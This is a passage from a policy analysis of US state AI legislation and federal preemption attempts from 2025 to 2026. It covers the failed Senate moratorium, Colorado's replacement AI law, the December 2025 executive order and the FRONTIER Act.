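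The figure of 33 probably understates what companies face. A count of recent AI bills leaves out California's rules on automated decisions, which are regulations under an existing privacy law. A company also has to read a law to learn that it is exempt, and Thierer noted that states define even "artificial intelligence" differently. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, makes the similar point that the main burden is the inconsistency between the rules, more than any one of them. Even so, the patchwork of mid-2025 was closer to a few dozen laws than to a thousand, and it mattered much more to a national lender or a chatbot company than to a typical small business.

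State AI regulation has not grown as quickly as the moratorium's supporters feared. Thierer told Congress that the moratorium's defeat had made it "open season" for more state regulation, and the number of bills rose to over 1,500 in 2026 by Engine's count. But Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and that the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. He thinks federal threats against state AI laws may explain part of the fall, although states with more broadband money at risk were not clearly less likely to enact them.

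The evidence on cost is much thinner than the evidence on numbers. The letters from the Chamber, the Consumer Technology Association and NVCA don't estimate what state AI laws cost a company. The Chamber's survey measured owners' worry in 2024, when few of these laws were in force. An owner concerned about "legal or compliance issues" might have been thinking of copyright or customers' confidential data. Thierer's testimony refers to estimates by the policy analyst Will Rinehart but repeats none of the figures. As late as October 2026, the Chamber was complaining that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost businesses. The complaint is reasonable, but it also means that the Chamber had been asking Congress for a ten-year suspension of state laws without a good measure of the harm they did.

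### What general laws would have covered

Like Representative Obernolte, the Consumer Technology Association argued that neutral laws would still protect people, including from discrimination and safety risks. Thierer quoted a 2024 advisory in which the Massachusetts attorney general's office said existing consumer, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do in any other context. Hayden, who opposed a broad moratorium, partly agrees. He says many state laws on algorithmic discrimination restate that what is already illegal stays illegal when a company uses AI.

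General laws work less well when the victim cannot tell what happened. James Coleman, the president of the Colorado Senate, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that he once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied as James two weeks later and got it. The law already forbids employers to reject people because of race, but Coleman had reason to suspect this only because he applied twice, which few applicants do. If software screens the applications, a rejected person may not know that it played a part. The moratorium's exception for neutral laws would not have protected a requirement to tell applicants about the software.

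General laws can take years to resolve claims that chatbots caused harm. In his letter to Congress, Weiser described reports of chatbots that encouraged suicide or posed as licensed therapists. After a death, a family can sue under general negligence law, and a court may eventually decide what the company should have done. Weiser also noted that social media companies were invoking Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, against states' claims that their products harm children. Unlike general laws, the California and New York chatbot laws require companies to have a procedure ready for users who express suicidal thoughts.

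The supporters' argument was therefore weakest on disclosure and prevention, which account for much of what the AI-specific laws add.

### Whether a pause would have made Congress act

The Chamber wanted time for Congress to "consider and, as necessary, adopt tailored regulations", wording that allows Congress to decide none are necessary. NVCA asked for a moratorium "paired with thoughtful, adaptive federal standards", but the bill contained no such standards.

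Opponents worried that a pause would remove the reason to legislate. Companies ask for a federal law partly because state laws burden them, and a ten-year ban would have lifted that burden for five Congresses. The Internet Tax Freedom Act offers some support for this worry, since Congress repeatedly extended its three-year ban and made it permanent in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because nobody expected Congress to replace state internet taxes with federal ones.

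Events since the vote do not settle the question. States stayed free to regulate, yet a year later Brennen still described federal AI legislation as a possibility. State pressure had produced proposals but not a law. In March 2026, Hayden recounts, the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would displace state rules, and officials cited the state laws to justify it.

Weiser conceded that state action "risks creating a patchwork quilt of obligations" and wrote that the best federal law would preempt the states in most areas. But he wanted Congress to write the standard before displacing state laws. That order seems more likely to produce a standard, because industry would have to help pass one to get the preemption it wants.

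### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law was the supporters' main example of what states get wrong. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses using such systems had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's likely impact, among other duties. Critics called it too complex, and shortly after it passed Polis set up a working group to revise it. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026.

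The law never took effect. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. Weiser, who had urged legislators to revise the law, joined xAI and the department in asking for a delay. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27.

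Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it within two weeks, and Polis signed it on May 14. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. A business must instead tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. They can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give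 a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

Supporters of the moratorium can say that Colorado proved them right. Businesses spent two years preparing for a law that Governor Jared Polis doubted from the start. The law's own sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" when Polis signed its replacement. Other states have also turned away from Colorado's approach, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

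Opponents can answer that the state corrected its own mistake before the law bound anyone, as Weiser had recommended for flawed state laws. The moratorium would have suspended the 2024 law, but it would also have made the narrower replacement unenforceable. This is the better argument, although Colorado acted under pressure from a lawsuit backed by the federal government. And because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody learned whether its impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost, so other states could learn only that the law was politically hard to keep.

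The argument about cost is now over the details of the replacement. Colorado's Attorney General filed draft rules in August 2026 and revised them in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the Chamber's objections. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan after reading a system's recommendation to refuse it. Under the draft, the state would presume that the system had materially influenced the decision unless the bank could show otherwise, for example by showing that the officer had reviewed the case independently. The Chamber replies that agreement does not prove influence. That is true, but the bank, unlike the applicant, has the records of how its officer decided.

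The Chamber has a stronger case on data sources. The draft would require businesses to name each source of personal data, including sources their suppliers used, and Crenshaw argues that many businesses could not trace these sources. The Chamber also wants the first duties to take effect at least twelve months after the rules are final. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

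The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* treats that date as depending on Weiser's office finishing the rules in time. Enforcement may start later, because the April court order also covers the replacement law and bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

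## The Senate vote and the later attempts at preemption

By the last weekend of June 2025, Ted Cruz had the parliamentarian's conditional approval for the moratorium but not a secure majority. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and an amendment to remove the provision needed 51 votes. If all 47 Democrats and independents supported it, four Republicans would be enough. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, four had spoken against the provision from the start of the Senate debate. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. If Cruz could win her over, the amendment might fail.

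### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a weaker version. It would have lasted five years instead of ten and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, but it kept the condition on broadband money.

Blackburn had a law in her own state to protect, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which gives people rights over their voices as well as their names and faces. Musicians backed it because AI can imitate a singer from recordings. The act also lets people sue anyone who distributes software made mainly to produce unauthorised imitations.

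Critics thought the exemptions weak because an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase that courts would have had to interpret. The ELVIS Act burdens voice-cloning programs by making their distributors liable, so a distributor could have used the condition to challenge it. State laws on the algorithms that recommend posts to children were vulnerable in the same way, because they work by burdening those algorithms. Maria Cantwell said the amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" and called it "Section 230 on steroids". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the burden test might lead to many lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork, presumably because courts would disagree about what counts as a burden.

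Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On the morning of July 1 she told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She said Congress had passed no online privacy law and had not passed the NO FAKES Act, which would let people act against unauthorised digital copies of themselves, or the COPIED Act, on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The states had passed laws on these subjects.

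### What the vote measured

Blackburn and Cantwell then joined Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators can force votes on successive amendments to a budget bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, and President Trump signed it on July 4.

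The tally greatly overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike his own provision. The count might have been nearly even a day earlier, but once Blackburn changed sides, the provision's supporters had probably lost their majority, and voting to keep it would only have put them on record on the losing side. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he partly blamed "outside interests" for its collapse.

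Senators could vote to strike the moratorium without opposing preemption in general. Cantwell said that removing the provision gave the Senate time to write a national framework. Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had first approved the moratorium, promised to keep working for "state preemption in the end".

### How much state officials mattered

NCSL and the attorneys general had made their main objections before the House passed the moratorium, but House members never voted on it separately. In the Senate, any member could force a separate vote, and a simple majority could remove the provision. This procedural difference explains much of the difference in outcome. By the end of June, House passage of the final bill was also less certain. The House had passed its version by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who said they would reject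 the final bill if the AI language stayed in.

Broadband money probably mattered less at the end than it had earlier in June. By then the parliamentarian had limited the condition to the new $500 million, and Blackburn had accepted the condition in her deal with Cruz. She was concerned about children and artists and had negotiated exemptions for both, but she abandoned the deal when she concluded that it could do them more harm. The groups that spoke for children and artists therefore probably had the most influence on the decisive vote.

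State officials mattered less directly. They had written the laws that Blackburn defended, and 17 Republican governors had shown in a letter that a senator could oppose the moratorium and still support Trump's bill. The letter came two days before the compromise, but Blackburn still accepted a five-year moratorium. A bipartisan AI working group of state legislators said afterwards that the fight had "further united us".

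### The defence bill

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republicans were circulating new preemption language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it often carries unrelated measures that would struggle to pass alone. Unlike a reconciliation bill, it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed Democratic support.

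Industry gained a new argument that month when the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that CCIA itself supplied the assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate therefore did little to provide the missing evidence about what state laws cost the companies that follow them.

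NCSL's task force on AI, 36 attorneys general and more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress against the plan. Forty attorneys general had written in May, so their opposition had largely held. Republicans dropped the measure from the defence bill in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also describes a $150 million lobbying fight in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was a leading defender of state laws, with money from donors concerned about AI safety. By then state officials had wealthy allies as well as wealthy opponents, so their own influence is harder to isolate than in June.

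### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. It also directed White House officials to recommend a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains.

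A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, an objection that Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, raised within days of the order. The order could therefore work only through lawsuits, grant conditions and pressure on legislators.

Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing course. But its legislators had wanted to revise the AI Act long before the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit, so the department may only have sped up a change that was already likely.

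On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only records how an agency reads the law, so a court would still have to accept the theory. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as unclear whether the task force or the commission would obtain a court ruling before Congress acted.

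The order did not stop states from legislating. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that members of both parties kept introducing more AI bills, although by Brennen's count fewer became law in the first half of the year. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont had also voiced concern about differing state rules, but he signed the bill.

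### Preemption with federal rules attached

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month Blackburn proposed "one federal rulebook for AI" in a draft she presented as a way to write Trump's order into law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that House Democrats introduced a competing bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, to protect states' power to regulate. Blackburn's draft may be consistent with her objection in July 2025 that Congress was blocking state laws without having passed its own, since it offered federal rules for children and creators.

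The first bipartisan proposal came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had defended the moratorium, while Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had signed a letter against it in June 2025. Their draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and only for three years. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI.

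In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government and could have received the companies' non-public reports, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). The draft thus met the condition the attorneys general had set a year earlier.

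The narrower scope addressed most of the complaints from 2025. Utah's H.B. 452, for example, would probably have survived because it regulates how AI is used. But the line between development and use is not always clear. A supplier might argue that requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is not human regulates how the chatbot is built.

In June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the draft. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the provision in court against state laws that the provision's sponsors meant to spare. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that 51 of them had also signed the June 2025 letter, which had 260 signatures from all fifty states. The second letter had fewer signatories from fewer states, but three quarters of them were new. ARI organised both letters, so the totals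 partly reflect its efforts.

The legislators also complained that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That complaint was fair in 2025 but only partly true in 2026. The draft did replace the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office said it would "federalize". But its preemption covered the development of any AI model, while its safety plans covered only very large developers and catastrophic risk. California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, would have lost its force. The legislators worried that the same would happen to laws against training models on child abuse material or in ways that lead to discrimination against workers and homebuyers.

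The dispute had moved from whether Congress would replace state laws to how much of them it would replace and whether states could go further. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI, whose lawyers had criticised the drafting of the moratorium, called the new draft the best federal attempt so far to govern the most advanced systems. But it advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, and recommended a similar bill with narrower preemption.

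### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took much of that advice. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill expressly exempts general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules on what they buy.

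| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for five years, with exemptions subject to a burden test | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Safety duties for the largest developers |
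| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Safety plans, audits and incident reports in the same areas |

The change split the opponents of preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the two analyses of the moratorium's text, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from Lori Trahan's office, but even there several supporters wanted changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready, because companies could otherwise face a period with neither.

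Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a further revision, which would replace the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal bill would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Trahan has not released the full text. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which can be difficult if, for example, a state requires companies to report incidents sooner than the federal law does but counts fewer events as incidents. A floor would also leave much of the variation that the industry wanted to remove, because each state could add duties.

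### The position in December 2026

NCSL's 2026 policy, which a Washington Democrat and a Utah Republican introduced, still "strongly opposes any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration" to preempt state AI laws. But NCSL also asks Congress to require risk evaluations of the most advanced models before release and targeted reporting on models that pose serious national security or public safety risks. It wants clauses that preserve state laws, and transition periods during which states can keep enforcing them. A slightly revised text in NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026) adds concerns about electoral deepfakes and civil rights. Trahan's proposed floor comes closer to these requests than any earlier preemption proposal, although NCSL's wording, read literally, rules it out too.

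Other state officials have asked for federal action more directly. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that in September, 23 states urged Congress to regulate AI because of risks to national security and infrastructure. On November 22 the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development while states govern how people and organisations use AI. Utah's Spencer Cox, one of the governors behind the plan, signed both H.B. 452 and the governors' 2025 letter. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). Their proposed split between federal and state roles resembles the sponsors' own, so Congress may find the governors easier to satisfy than NCSL.

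*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on a separate Senate bill between Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws the bill would override.

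As of late November, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium began. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
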